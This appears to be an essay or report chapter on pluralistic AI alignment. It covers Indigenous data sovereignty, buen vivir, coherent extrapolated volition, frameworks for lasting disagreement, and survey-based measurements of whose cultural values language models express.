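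Te Hiku Media does not release Māori data openly, and it decides requests for access according to *tikanga*, Māori custom. Under its *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, outsiders may use its language tools if their intentions fit Māori customs and values. Kukutai (2024) reports in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that they must sign a binding agreement not to use the tools for surveillance, tracking or mining Māori data. Under a separate licence for its transcription service, the *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, customers remain guardians of whatever they upload but may not use the service to build Māori datasets or language models. Gazibara reports in *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights* that Te Hiku has also turned down technology companies that wanted to buy rights to its speech engine.

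Refusing is easier for an organisation with its own equipment. *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022) mentions that Te Hiku bought a powerful computer at half price to train its models. Another Māori company, Āhau, makes software for recording family genealogies. Kukutai explains that the data stay encrypted on families' devices or their kinship group's computer, so Āhau has no records to hand over.

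The computer scientist Te Taka Keegan has declined to publish a Māori text-to-speech model based on the voice of a speaker named Katipa. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports that he is discussing the model's guardianship with her three tribes because he thinks guardianship should belong to them rather than to his university.

These protections have limits. A contract binds only those who sign it, so it does not stop a company from collecting Māori speech elsewhere. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. Te Hiku itself warns that withholding knowledge from outsiders may also keep it from the people it belongs to. This is a particular risk because 84 per cent of the five tribes' members live outside the Far North.

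### Why refusing differs from being counted

Suppose a company wants the recordings. Each of 2,500 contributors would lose 10 units of utility if the company got them, and each of a million language learners would gain 0.1. The total gain is 100,000 and the total loss is 25,000, so a system that adds up utilities would release the recordings. If the contributors have a right to refuse, the larger total gain alone does not justify the release. The learners can still try to persuade the contributors or offer them better terms.

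People must also give a builder information before it can count their preferences. If someone refuses to rate replies for a company, they are absent from its dataset, and the reward model learns only from the people who gave ratings. The builder could ask people whether they object to the whole project, but if it merely added their objections to the other answers, the majority could outvote them.

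However, a right to refuse does not give a community influence over other people's systems. A tribe that withholds its recordings has no say in what a company's assistant tells a Māori user about their grandmother, and the company may train the assistant on worse material. To have that influence, the tribe would also need to help write the assistant's rules.

Copyright and privacy law already let individuals withhold some things, and Māori data guardianship adds a right that belongs to a group. The computer scientist Kevin Shedlock argues in The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* that information about a family or tribe is "inherently collective". One person's consent would therefore not be enough, as in the Ubuntu approach to privacy. The grandmother could not decide alone to let a company use stories about her cousins.

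### Buen vivir in Ecuador

*Sumak kawsay* is a phrase in Kichwa, an Indigenous language of Ecuador, for a full life in a community and in balance with nature. The usual Spanish translation is *buen vivir*, or "living well". Carlos Viteri Gualinga, a Kichwa anthropologist from the Amazon, wrote in 2002 that his people had no concept of development as a line leading from a worse condition to a better one. The Aymara of Bolivia have a related idea, *suma qamaña*.

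In 2008, Ecuadorians approved a constitution whose preamble makes sumak kawsay an aim of public life. Article 71 gives nature, or Pacha Mama, a right to exist and to maintain its natural cycles, and Article 72 gives it a right to restoration. A court can therefore find that a mine has violated a forest's rights without first finding that it has harmed a person.

A builder working from buen vivir would decide what level of service is good enough, and would not use more water and electricity to improve it beyond that. A system that maximises a score has no such stopping point. An assistant might also ask the user whether the family could live well without the foreign salary, but it should not assume that they could. After a banking crisis in 1999, many Ecuadorians went abroad to work and left their children with grandparents because there was too little money at home.

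The Ecuadorian state did not consistently follow the idea. President Rafael Correa's government turned buen vivir into national plans with numerical targets and relied heavily on oil to pay for public services. In 2007, Correa offered not to drill for oil in part of Yasuní National Park if other countries contributed $3.6 billion. They had paid only about $13 million when he withdrew the offer in 2013. Viteri Gualinga, by then a legislator in Correa's party, chaired the committee that recommended drilling.

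A defender of Correa could say that clinics and schools are part of living well, and could fairly complain that rich countries had refused to share the cost of protecting the forest. But a principle that is set aside whenever oil is valuable differs little from ordinary development policy. The constitution outlasted the government's interpretation of it. In 2021, the Constitutional Court stopped mining in the Los Cedros cloud forest, partly because of nature's rights. In 2023, about 59 per cent of voters voted to end drilling in the disputed part of Yasuní, though the government missed the one-year deadline for withdrawing.

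An AI company could likewise put "kinship" or "buen vivir" in its published principles without changing much. Outsiders could judge the company's sincerity by whether they can enforce the principle and whether the company has ever given up anything profitable because of it.

### A world in which many worlds fit

The Colombian anthropologist Arturo Escobar doubts that one plan should govern everybody, even a good one. In *Designs for the Pluriverse* (2018), he adopts an aim of the Zapatistas, a largely Maya movement in southern Mexico, who want a world in which many worlds fit. By "worlds" he means realities, which he thinks different ways of life bring into being. A mining company may see a mountain as a deposit of ore, while an Andean community knows it as a being to whom its members owe offerings. In Escobar's view, anyone who calls the community's understanding a mere belief has already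 sided with the company.

A builder does not have to accept this, since arsenic in a river will poison an engineer and a villager alike, whatever the river means to each. A more modest version of Escobar's view is that people should be able to go on living by their own understanding of things. That version still doesn't resolve every conflict, including the one between the company and the community over who gets the mountain.

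Escobar recommends *autonomous design*, in which communities use their own knowledge to shape how they live. Like Yuk Hui, he questions whether one kind of technology suits everyone. Varshney's adapters would let a community adjust a model someone else built. Under Escobar's approach, the community would first decide whether it wanted an AI assistant at all, and it might prefer a transcription tool.

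### Who speaks for a river

Article 71 of Ecuador's constitution lets any person or community ask the authorities to enforce nature's rights. In 2011, two foreign residents won a case on behalf of the Vilcabamba River after a provincial government dumped debris from a road into it. New Zealand uses appointed guardians instead. A 2017 law made the Whanganui River a legal person, and the river's tribes and the government each nominate one of the two people who jointly represent it.

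Under Ecuador's rule, a government can't block claims on a river's behalf by choosing a compliant guardian, but people who barely know the river can also represent it. New Zealand gives a formal role to tribes with long ties to the river, but the government nominates half of the guardianship. A company planning a data centre that would draw water from a river could consult the river's guardians and publish its plans for anyone to challenge. Others can check some of what a guardian says by measuring the river's flow and temperature and surveying its fish.

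Ancestors' wishes are harder to establish. Recordings may show what they wanted in their own time, but an outsider cannot check an elder's report of what they want now, and the elder may have a stake in the answer. A builder who doesn't believe that stones speak can still respect a community's authority over its own land and recordings, much as a doctor can respect a patient's religious refusal of a blood transfusion. Respecting that authority does not oblige the builder to impose the ancestors' wishes on outsiders, or on a member of the community who rejects them. An assistant could ask the user whether the family has land or graves to look after, and who would do it if the user left, but it should not tell the user what the dead would say.

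### When members disagree

In *Māori Data Sovereignty Licences*, Taiuru (2021) points out that no single group represents all Māori and most iwi (tribes) do not elect their representatives. Taiuru adapted Te Hiku's licence into versions for families, clans, tribes, marae (communal meeting places) and Māori organisations, so a family can control its own data without leaving every decision to its tribe.

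Te Hiku promised contributors that they would still own their audio, but Shedlock considers individual ownership of data a Pākehā (New Zealand European) idea. The difference matters when a contributor wants something her relatives oppose. Taiuru's principles call for balancing individual and collective rights, and allow collective rights to prevail in some contexts. That is reasonable if she wants to publish a genealogy that her relatives hold sacred, but much less so if they want to keep using an interview about her own life that she now regrets. Before recording, a builder should agree with contributors on who will decide how the recordings are used, whether contributors can withdraw, and what will happen to the recordings after a contributor dies.

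Indigenous control of a system can also leave individuals with little freedom. In a short story in the position paper, the Northern Cheyenne engineer Michael Running Wolf imagines a Hawaiʻi that has regained sovereignty and requires visitors to use an AI guide called Kuanoʻo. The guide teaches them the islands' history, penalises them for speaking other languages in most public settings, and uses social credit scores to encourage respectful behaviour. Hawaiians would set the rules, but a visitor penalised unfairly would still need to be able to appeal to someone other than Kuanoʻo.

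## Designing for disagreement that does not go away

Te Hiku Media is accountable to five specific tribes. An assistant with users in Durban, Cairo and Rotterdam has no single community to answer to, and its users will disagree about a grandchild's obligations. Designers who don't want to adopt a particular tradition for such a system disagree about whether people would reach agreement if they knew enough and reasoned well enough. If people would, designers could aim for whatever they would agree on. If not, designers have to help people share the system while they continue to disagree.

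### What people would want if they knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, gave the best-known version of the hopeful answer. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Fred chose A, but in an obvious sense he wants B, and Yudkowsky calls this Fred's *volition*. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should start from humankind's volition, which is what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together.

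The last condition partly addresses the complaint that alignment treats people as separate choosers. The AI would have to work out how people would change by living with one another. Yudkowsky did not want it to extrapolate what someone would become alone in a padded cell.

The volition is *coherent* where many people's extrapolated wishes support one another. This differs from a majority vote, because a weak and confused preference held by 60 per cent of humanity could lose to a strong and settled one held by 10 per cent. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to require more agreement to make something happen than to prevent something. He also wanted it to leave people's options open where the future depends on decisions they have not yet made. If their wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should "fail visibly and safely".

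So his "yes" is qualified. He thought it quite unlikely that there was a single grand theory of morality to find. He mainly wanted to stop programmers from writing their own morality into a machine. Humanity's volition could also replace his scheme with something else.

The user with the job offer shows how hard the extrapolation would be. If they would regret leaving as much as staying, their volition is what Yudkowsky calls *muddled*. They may also wish both to feel less guilt and to be more devoted. Somebody has to specify which of these wishes counts, which arguments the wiser user would have heard, and from whom. Ten imagined years among Confucian scholars could make the user a different person than ten years among liberal economists would, and either person might be glad of the change.

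Yudkowsky also thought that a helpful friend should do only what the other person would readily accept once it was explained. People are bad at extrapolating what others would want, and too fond of interfering for others' own good. An assistant should be at least as cautious with a stranger. It can mention a carer's benefit that the user has never heard of, but it should not act on what a wiser version of the user might want.

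### Treating disagreement as permanent

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the premise that under ideal conditions, rational people who kept talking would end up with the same ethics. They compare the axiom to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace and still have a consistent geometry.

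They give two main reasons not to assume that ideal reasoners would agree. The first is that some disagreements have survived education, information and plenty of time to think. The second is that people learn most rules by growing up with them, and cannot reliably tell which ones cooperation depends on and which are arbitrary. Neither reason proves that ideal reasoners would disagree, since nobody has observed an ideal reasoner. But the people who use an AI system are not ideal reasoners, so it is safer for its builders to plan for lasting disagreement.

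Leibo and colleagues go too far when they extend this to facts, which they say depend on culturally contingent standards of evidence. Whether the grandmother's new tablets are dangerous to take with her old ones does not depend on her culture. Leibo and colleagues do accept that better information can settle some disputes, and an assistant should try to settle a quarrel that way before treating it as a clash of values.

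Leibo and colleagues are also a little unfair to Yudkowsky, whose plan allowed for people's wishes to diverge. Their real disagreement with him is that he lets people's idealised wishes override their present ones, which they think makes it easy to dismiss anyone who doesn't fit the designer's picture of good reasoning.

They would rather ask how people can live together. People who disagree deeply already do so with the help of courts, legislatures, traffic rules and habits of compromise. For AI, this leads to four principles:

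- *Context.* A system should know where it is and whom it is helping. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant is out of place in technical support. Without such information, developers choose bland defaults that will not offend anyone.
- *Community customisation.* Communities should shape the norms of the systems they use, within "broader societal constraints".
- *Continual adaptation.* A system should keep learning from approval and disapproval after its release.
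- *Many centres of governance.* Users, app developers, platforms and regulators should each decide some things.

More context means less privacy, as Leibo and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest measures such as processing data on the user's own device, but these would not answer the Ubuntu objection that the grandmother has not consented either.

Continual adaptation carries a different risk, because the people who enforce a norm are usually louder than those who suffer under it. Leibo and colleagues call for decentralised mechanisms that grow stronger when somebody tries to manipulate the feedback, but they do not describe one. They also care a great deal about stability, which they say coercion and inertia can produce. A family may be stable because the daughter has given up arguing. A builder therefore needs another standard for deciding which stable arrangements are acceptable.

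### Three kinds of pluralistic system

*Pluralistic alignment* means designing AI systems to serve people whose values conflict. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways of doing this. One takes its name from the Overton window, the range of policies the public considers acceptable at a given time.

| Kind of pluralism | What the user with the job offer gets | What the builder must settle first |
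|---|---|---|
| *Overton*: present all the reasonable answers | The case for going, the case for staying, and compromises such as going for a year | Which answers are reasonable |
| *Steerable*: answer from a chosen viewpoint | Advice from a Confucian, Catholic or liberal viewpoint, for example | Which viewpoints to offer, and who chooses |
| *Distributional*: match the spread of answers in a population | Reply A with a 60 per cent chance and reply B with a 40 per cent chance, if the population divides that way | Which population to match |

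Overton pluralism suits requests for advice because it shows users options they may not have considered. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Developers may add restrictions, such as safety rules. Overton pluralism risks false balance, where a reply presents a fringe view as equal to a well-supported one. A full list of options may also be little help to someone who has already considered them at length.

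Steering gives a more definite answer, but it can reduce a tradition to a stereotype. A "Confucian" reply might tell the user to obey their mother without mentioning the duty to disagree with her respectfully. Steering also lets users pick whichever viewpoint excuses what they already want to do. This is less of a problem if the assistant also mentions what the chosen tradition would require of them.

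Distributional pluralism is a poor way to give advice, because two users with the same problem could get opposite replies by chance. It is more useful to a researcher who wants to simulate a survey before paying for a real one. A model that matched the Dutch answers to the World Values Survey would answer yes 12 times in 100 when asked whether adult children must provide long-term care for their parents. It would also repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

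A builder can combine these designs by having the assistant set out the range of answers first, then help the user think one through on request. The user would then choose the viewpoint, although that choice would also affect the grandmother.

### Fair ways to choose principles

Someone still has to decide which answers are reasonable. Gabriel argues that builders should look for principles that people can accept as fair while keeping their different moral beliefs. He considers three ways to find such principles, two of which come from the philosopher John Rawls.

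An *overlapping consensus* exists when people support the same principle for different reasons, as people of different faiths might support an off switch that works. Relying on one requires very little of anyone, but it covers only what people already agree on, and they mostly don't agree on the duties of grandchildren.

People behind a *veil of ignorance* choose principles without knowing who they will turn out to be. Someone who might be the user, the mother, the grandmother or the aunt left to do the washing would probably want an assistant that mentions all four. This is a useful correction when only the user is typing. But the veil also hides people's own families and faiths from them while they choose. A Confucian who thinks people are the sum of their roles may object that without those roles there is nobody left to choose. The veil is therefore not neutral between different ideas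 of what a person is. A builder could keep most of the benefit by asking real people, who know their own families and faiths, to argue for a rule from each position in turn.

Gabriel's remaining option is social choice, which combines people's views by voting or a similar method. It has the same problems with cycles, near-copies and strength of feeling as any other method of combining preferences.

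### Norms for an assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that people agree only on the standards for a particular job. Patients expect a nurse to wash her hands, keep their secrets and explain the treatment, but not to share their religion. Similarly, the people an AI system affects would negotiate norms for its role, and different roles would have different norms.

People who could never agree on whether the user should go might still agree on how an assistant should discuss it. The assistant might have to ask what the grandmother wants, name who else would be affected, admit when it is giving one view among several, and never contact the mother on its own initiative. A hospital's discharge-planning assistant could have stricter duties to the grandmother, since she would be the hospital's patient.

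If only developers and paying customers negotiate the norms, the norms will suit them. Even if everyone takes part, the result may be bad. Kazeev and Phan (2026) object in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that when the negotiators hold harmful values, the procedure may endorse those values.

### Giving values more structure

Once people have agreed on a norm, developers usually write it down as ordinary text. Edelman and colleagues think this is too loose. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an assistant told to "be helpful" could supply them, refuse, or explain the concepts, and could defend any of the three. If it then does harm, its developers will struggle to tell which word it misread. Slogans can also easily end up among the norms, because plain text doesn't distinguish a value from a campaign message.

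Edelman and colleagues want to restrict the form of a value without dictating its content, much as grammar restricts sentences. They group the possible restrictions under four headings:

- A value must concern the right sort of thing, such as what someone considers part of living well, and not merely a means to something else.
- It must be connected to real situations or practices.
- It must pass some basic test of fitness, such as helping people to cooperate.
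- It must improve on a value that people already hold.

They describe this approach as "still mostly theoretical". One of the few working examples comes from three of the same researchers, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024). For *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, they recruited 500 people through Prolific to represent Americans by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three messages to a chatbot. One was about a Christian girl considering an abortion, another was about a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do homework, and the third asked what weapons the January 6th rioters had used.

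GPT-4 then interviewed the participants about what the chatbot should consider. If someone answered with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it asked what they had paid attention to in their own choices. It summarised each interview on a *values card*, a short list of things to look out for when choosing. One person might want the chatbot to help the girl decide without imposing an agenda, while another might want it to help her find people with more life experience. The interviews produced a card for 97 per cent of participants.

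In the next stage, GPT-4 wrote short stories about characters who moved from one value to another. Participants judged whether each character had become wiser, meaning that the new value clarified what had mattered about the old one or balanced it against something else. When most participants said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that type of situation. These arrows make up the *moral graph*.

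The researchers found the leading values using PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. A value scores well if arrows lead to it from other values that score well. Suppose some people judge A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A. D then benefits from both judgments, even though nobody has compared it with B. The researchers liken this to filling a job by asking everyone to recommend the best person they know, then following the recommendations.

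The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. The researchers left out conflicts they could not resolve, which happened about 4 per cent of the time. Participants typically took 15 minutes. Afterwards, 89.1 per cent felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought their own value had a fair place in the graph. The process scored higher on these kinds of questions than a rerun of the voting method from Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*.

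One result suggests that the graph can reflect participants' experience. In 60 conversations about the abortion question, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and they expressed "informed autonomy" more often than any other value. As more judgments came in, this value rose to the top of the PageRank results but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one value on one question.

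The arrows are weaker evidence than they look. GPT-4 wrote every story to make the change seem like a gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could test this with stories that reverse each change. If participants approved of those too, the arrows would mostly reflect GPT-4's skill as a writer. The high satisfaction figures show that people liked the process, not that the winning values are wise. The researchers had also not yet trained a model on the graph.

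All the participants were American, and people in another country might not rank a kind of autonomy highest. The participants were also judging how a chatbot should talk to the girl, so they did not have to agree on whether abortion is wrong. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people can agree on norms for an assistant's role than that their moral views would converge.

### Human rights as a floor

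Each of these designs needs an outer limit. Leibo and colleagues have their societal constraints, and Sorensen and colleagues would rule out some viewpoints, such as hate speech. Human rights are an obvious candidate, and Gabriel treats them as a possible overlapping consensus because their defenders have found support for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. A limit based on human rights would stop an assistant from helping the user's relatives hide a passport or force a marriage, whatever norms the community had chosen.

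Critics reply that human rights are Western. Leibo and colleagues argue that supposedly neutral principles "inevitably import assumptions from particular thick moral traditions", meaning the detailed moralities of particular cultures. In 1947, the American Anthropological Association warned the United Nations against basing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights only on the values of western Europe and America. When the General Assembly adopted it a year later, much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule and had no vote.

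The history is more mixed than that. Hansa Mehta, an Indian delegate, had "all men" changed to "all human beings" in the first article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the Chinese diplomat P. C. Chang brought Confucian ideas to the drafting. Article 29 recognises that everyone has duties to the community. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which African states adopted in 1981, includes a duty to respect one's parents and support them if they are in need. Under that charter, the user's mother would have an explicit duty to the grandmother.

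Who objects also matters. The eight countries that abstained from the 1948 vote on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights included South Africa, whose government was introducing apartheid, and Saudi Arabia, which opposed a right to change one's religion. A government may call a right foreign because that right would limit its power. An AI developer who hears that a community rejects part of a minimum standard of rights should find out whether its wives, converts and lower castes reject it too.

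The charge is stronger against whoever interprets the rights. A company in California that applies the Declaration to a family in Lagos will rely on its own sense of what counts as coercion. It could reduce this problem by using regional charters and asking local lawyers, including some who represent women and minorities, how to apply them.

Leibo and colleagues would accept some firm limits as practical rules that protect pluralism, but not as timeless truths. A rule against forced marriage could be worded the same way on either view. But if a stable majority wanted the rule removed, someone who had defended it only as a means to peace would have less reason to refuse than someone who considered it a timeless truth.

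### Competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness

In a paper presented at a 2026 workshop on pluralistic alignment, Kazeev and Phan argued that pluralism should not come first. They want an AI system to pursue competence, which means solving the user's actual problem. Accuracy, honesty and lawfulness limit how it may do so, and it may not trade them for better results. It may not tell a kind lie even if the lie works, so it could not promise imaginary toy carts to children in a burning house to get them out. If no answer satisfies every limit, the system should refuse.

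Kazeev and Phan also consider what to do when the law conflicts with honesty. The European right to be forgotten requires search engines to leave out some true information about people. They would have an AI system comply as narrowly as the law allows and, where it can, tell the user that something is missing. If a government demands false statements, the system can decline to discuss the subject. If the government also forbids silence, the developer must obey or leave the market.

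This still leaves plenty of room for differences. An assistant should adapt its language, date formats and assumptions about food, as well as its advice on genuine trade-offs between values, such as individual freedom against collective duty. Kazeev and Phan consider it incompetent to ignore a culture's reliance on family in old age. Their position therefore does not favour reply A, even though they reject aggregated preferences as the target.

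They admit that any defence of their floor comes from some tradition. But they argue that the floor's parts differ from ordinary cultural values because each can be checked against something other than popularity: accuracy against reality, competence against outcomes, honesty against the system's own estimates, and lawfulness against whether rules are applied predictably.

That is convincing for accuracy, but less so for competence, because someone must decide which outcome to measure. Kazeev and Phan choose it based on the user's goal. An assistant that got the user abroad within a month would then count as competent even if nobody had arranged care for the grandmother. They would treat a dispute over the goal as a legitimate trade-off, but the grandmother can't dispute it because she isn't in the conversation.

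### Who is harmed by adapting to a majority

Kazeev and Phan make their strongest case with examples of what majorities accept. They cite a 2014 UNICEF estimate that about 80 per cent of the world's children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month. Hitting children at home remains legal in over 130 jurisdictions, and 67 countries criminalise consensual same-sex activity. A system that followed local opinion might tell a parent that a beating is good for a child, or tell a gay teenager that he is ill. In the first case, the child has no part in training the system and is usually not the one asking the question.

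Some of their other figures are weaker evidence. Roughly nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through *wasta*, or personal connections, was common. Kazeev and Phan present this as a preference, but people can report a practice they detest. The same applies to the 68 per cent of Europeans who agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services.

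Their floor also fails to rule out several of the harms they describe. A state can publish a law against gay sex and apply it predictably to everyone. An assistant could competently pursue a parent's goal of obedience. Accuracy would at least require the assistant to report the medical evidence against hitting children, but a family that refuses to let a daughter marry outside her caste need not be wrong about any fact. Kazeev and Phan say that safety rules against lawful but harmful replies would remain, but somebody has to write those rules. To exclude these cases, a builder needs the same rule of equal standing that would keep caste out of a community's adapter, and that rule is a principle of human rights. Human rights do not stop an assistant from flattering its users, so a builder has reason to adopt both floors.

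Even above the floor, adapting to a majority can hurt people who disagree with it. A builder can limit the damage by looking at whom each adaptation might hurt. If that is a user who can change the setting, the assistant can adapt freely. It should be more cautious if that is someone who cannot switch to another assistant, such as a child, a dependent grandmother or a wife who shares her husband's phone.

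Local control sometimes needs a higher authority to correct it. Leibo and colleagues cite the desegregation of American schools, which the federal government enforced against local opposition, as an example of a rule that people obeyed without agreeing with it. Black families in the towns that resisted would have gained little from a system that adapted to the local majority.

Central authorities also make mistakes, and an AI company has less claim to this power than a government that voters can remove. Kazeev and Phan propose publishing each version of the floor with the reasons for it, and letting affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. Individuals should be able to challenge it too, because a village is unlikely to complain on behalf of a daughter whom its norms keep at home.

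## Checking whose values a finished system expresses

People can challenge a system's values only if they can find out what those values are. A published constitution shows what a company intended, but training may not have achieved it, and buyers don't always check. Smart and colleagues report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because Anthropic claimed its Constitutional AI was aligned with human values, although nobody had independently evaluated that claim.

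### The survey test

Most researchers who check a model's values borrow questions from opinion surveys, because thousands of people in many countries have already answered them. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose multiple-choice questions from a cross-national survey, such as the World Values Survey.
2. Put each question to the model many times, in fresh conversations, and record how often it picks each answer. If the developer reveals the model's probabilities for the answers, use those instead.
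3. Work out what share of people in each country picked each answer.
4. Calculate the distance between the model's shares and each country's.
5. Average the distances over all the questions and see which countries are closest.

Suppose a survey asks whether adult children must care for their parents, and 70 per cent of a population agree, 20 per cent neither agree nor disagree, and 10 per cent disagree. A model gives these answers 98, 1 and 1 per cent of the time, respectively. The differences are 28, 19 and 9 percentage points, which add up to 56. Half of that, or 0.28, is the *total variation distance*. It is 0 if the model gives each answer as often as the population does, and 1 if the two have no answers in common.

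Very different models can get the same result:

| | Agree | Neither | Disagree | Total variation distance | Distance allowing for order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 70% | 20% | 10% | – | – |
| Near-unanimous model | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Hesitant model | 42% | 48% | 10% | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Divided model | 42% | 20% | 38% | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The near-unanimous model gives the majority's view almost every time. The hesitant model disagrees as often as people do, but is neutral in many cases where people would agree. The divided model disagrees nearly four times as often as people do. All three have the same figure, 0.28, so a tester who sees only that figure cannot tell them apart.

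The last column uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one set of shares into the other. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues chose it in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) because total variation ignores the order of the answers. If everybody answered "a great deal", total variation would be the same for a model that answered "a fair amount" as for one that answered "not at all".

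Neither distance shows who the 10 per cent are. If most of them are daughters who gave up work to care for a parent, a model could come close to the national figures and still miss the views of the people who know most about the duty. A small distance also doesn't show that a model gives good advice, since matching the spread of a population's opinions is more useful for simulating a survey than for helping a user.

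### From GPT-3 to current models

Santurkar and colleagues built one of the first large tests, OpinionQA, from 1,498 questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. They compared nine models' answers with those of the general public and of 60 groups within it. On most topics, the models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Training on human feedback moved models' answers towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. One model trained this way expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99 per cent of the time. However, even the generally liberal models gave some conservative answers about religion.

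Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, asked one of Anthropic's models 2,556 questions from international surveys. Its answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. When the model had to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35 per cent. In the survey, 41 per cent of Americans and 83 per cent of Russians chose the economy. When asked how a Russian would answer, the model sometimes gave stereotyped answers. For example, it called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 74 per cent of the time, compared with about 31 per cent of actual Russians.

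Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022), in *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, gave GPT-3 texts that expressed values from several countries and examined its responses. In some cases, the values in the responses shifted towards those dominant in the United States. Over 93 per cent of GPT-3's training data was in English. GPT-3 is now obsolete, but newer models show some of the same leanings.

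In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that ten Chinese and ten American models all answered questions about values more like Americans than like Chinese people, even though the Chinese government requires Chinese models to embed socialist values. They tested the models on 36 statements about morality and on 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia can be justified. They presented each item 20 times in each condition and compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. On the World Values Survey questions, the models' similarity to Chinese respondents was about 0.30 lower than their similarity to Americans, and being made in China narrowed that gap by only 0.03. Prompting the models in Chinese, or telling them to answer as a Chinese person, brought their answers only slightly closer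 to those of Chinese respondents.

The morality questionnaire doesn't separate the two populations very well. The average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese participants' answers. But all 20 models leaned further towards the Americans than that average did, so the questionnaire's weakness doesn't explain the whole result.

Differences within countries matter too. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, with 50,116 people in 30 countries. They used the European Social Survey, partly because models have probably seen the World Values Survey and its results in training. The models agreed most with Swedes and least with Bulgarians. The gap between the two was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about half a step on a five-point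 question. Within the whole sample, the models agreed more with richer and better-educated people, and less with Muslims than with any other group in the study. A wealthy graduate in Bulgaria may therefore agree with an assistant more than the national result suggests.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score, 0.745, but it tended to pick the middle of the scale. If people's answers were spread evenly over five options, a model that always picked the middle one would score 0.76 by this method, compared with 0.60 for one that always picked an extreme. A high score can therefore come from avoiding extremes. Wightman and colleagues found that this tendency did not explain the main differences between groups.

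A model may also be able to predict what people in a country think without answering as they would. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models in four ways. The table shows how much closer the model's answers were to people's real answers with each way of asking than with a plain English question. Negative numbers mean they were further away.

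| Model | Question in the local language | User says where they are from | Model answers as a person from there | Model predicts a local person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

GPT-5.4 was much better at predicting local opinion than at reflecting it in answers to users who mentioned a country. That may be the right behaviour, since a user from Jordan doesn't necessarily want the typical Jordanian answer. But it means a developer who tests a model by asking for predictions is testing its knowledge, and may learn little about the advice it gives.

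### Individualist or collectivist?

Jeripity Venkata found that models' advice on ten dilemmas favoured personal autonomy, and also compared that advice with survey answers from each user's country. On a five-point scale, the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the local answers. The gap was 1.85 for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. In Japan, the advice was 0.43 points less individualist than people's answers, perhaps because the models had learned an outdated stereotype. When the user wanted to challenge a manager, the models were also slightly more deferential than expected from the survey answers.

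The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. Jeripity Venkata subtracted a country's average answer to one survey question from a score that two AI judges gave the advice, even though the two numbers are on different scales. The paper also numbers the divorce question 45, whereas Haslett and colleagues, who used the same survey wave, list divorce among questions 177 to 195. This may be only a labelling mistake, but somebody should recheck the country figures before relying on them.

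A November 2025 comparison of Chinese and Western models seems to suggest the opposite. In *Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025) report that models from both regions favoured the community over the individual in 72 per cent of cases, and infer "deeply embedded collectivist orientations". They took the figure from an older study, *Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024), so it doesn't come from testing newer models.

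Yuan and colleagues had two language models write 1,730 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. They put every dilemma to 20 models in four wordings, counted a choice only if a model made it all four times, and left out the nine least consistent models. Liu and colleagues call the preference for the community the most rigid of those tested, but Yuan and colleagues found that models preferred truth to loyalty 93 per cent of the time and were more cautious about preferring the community.

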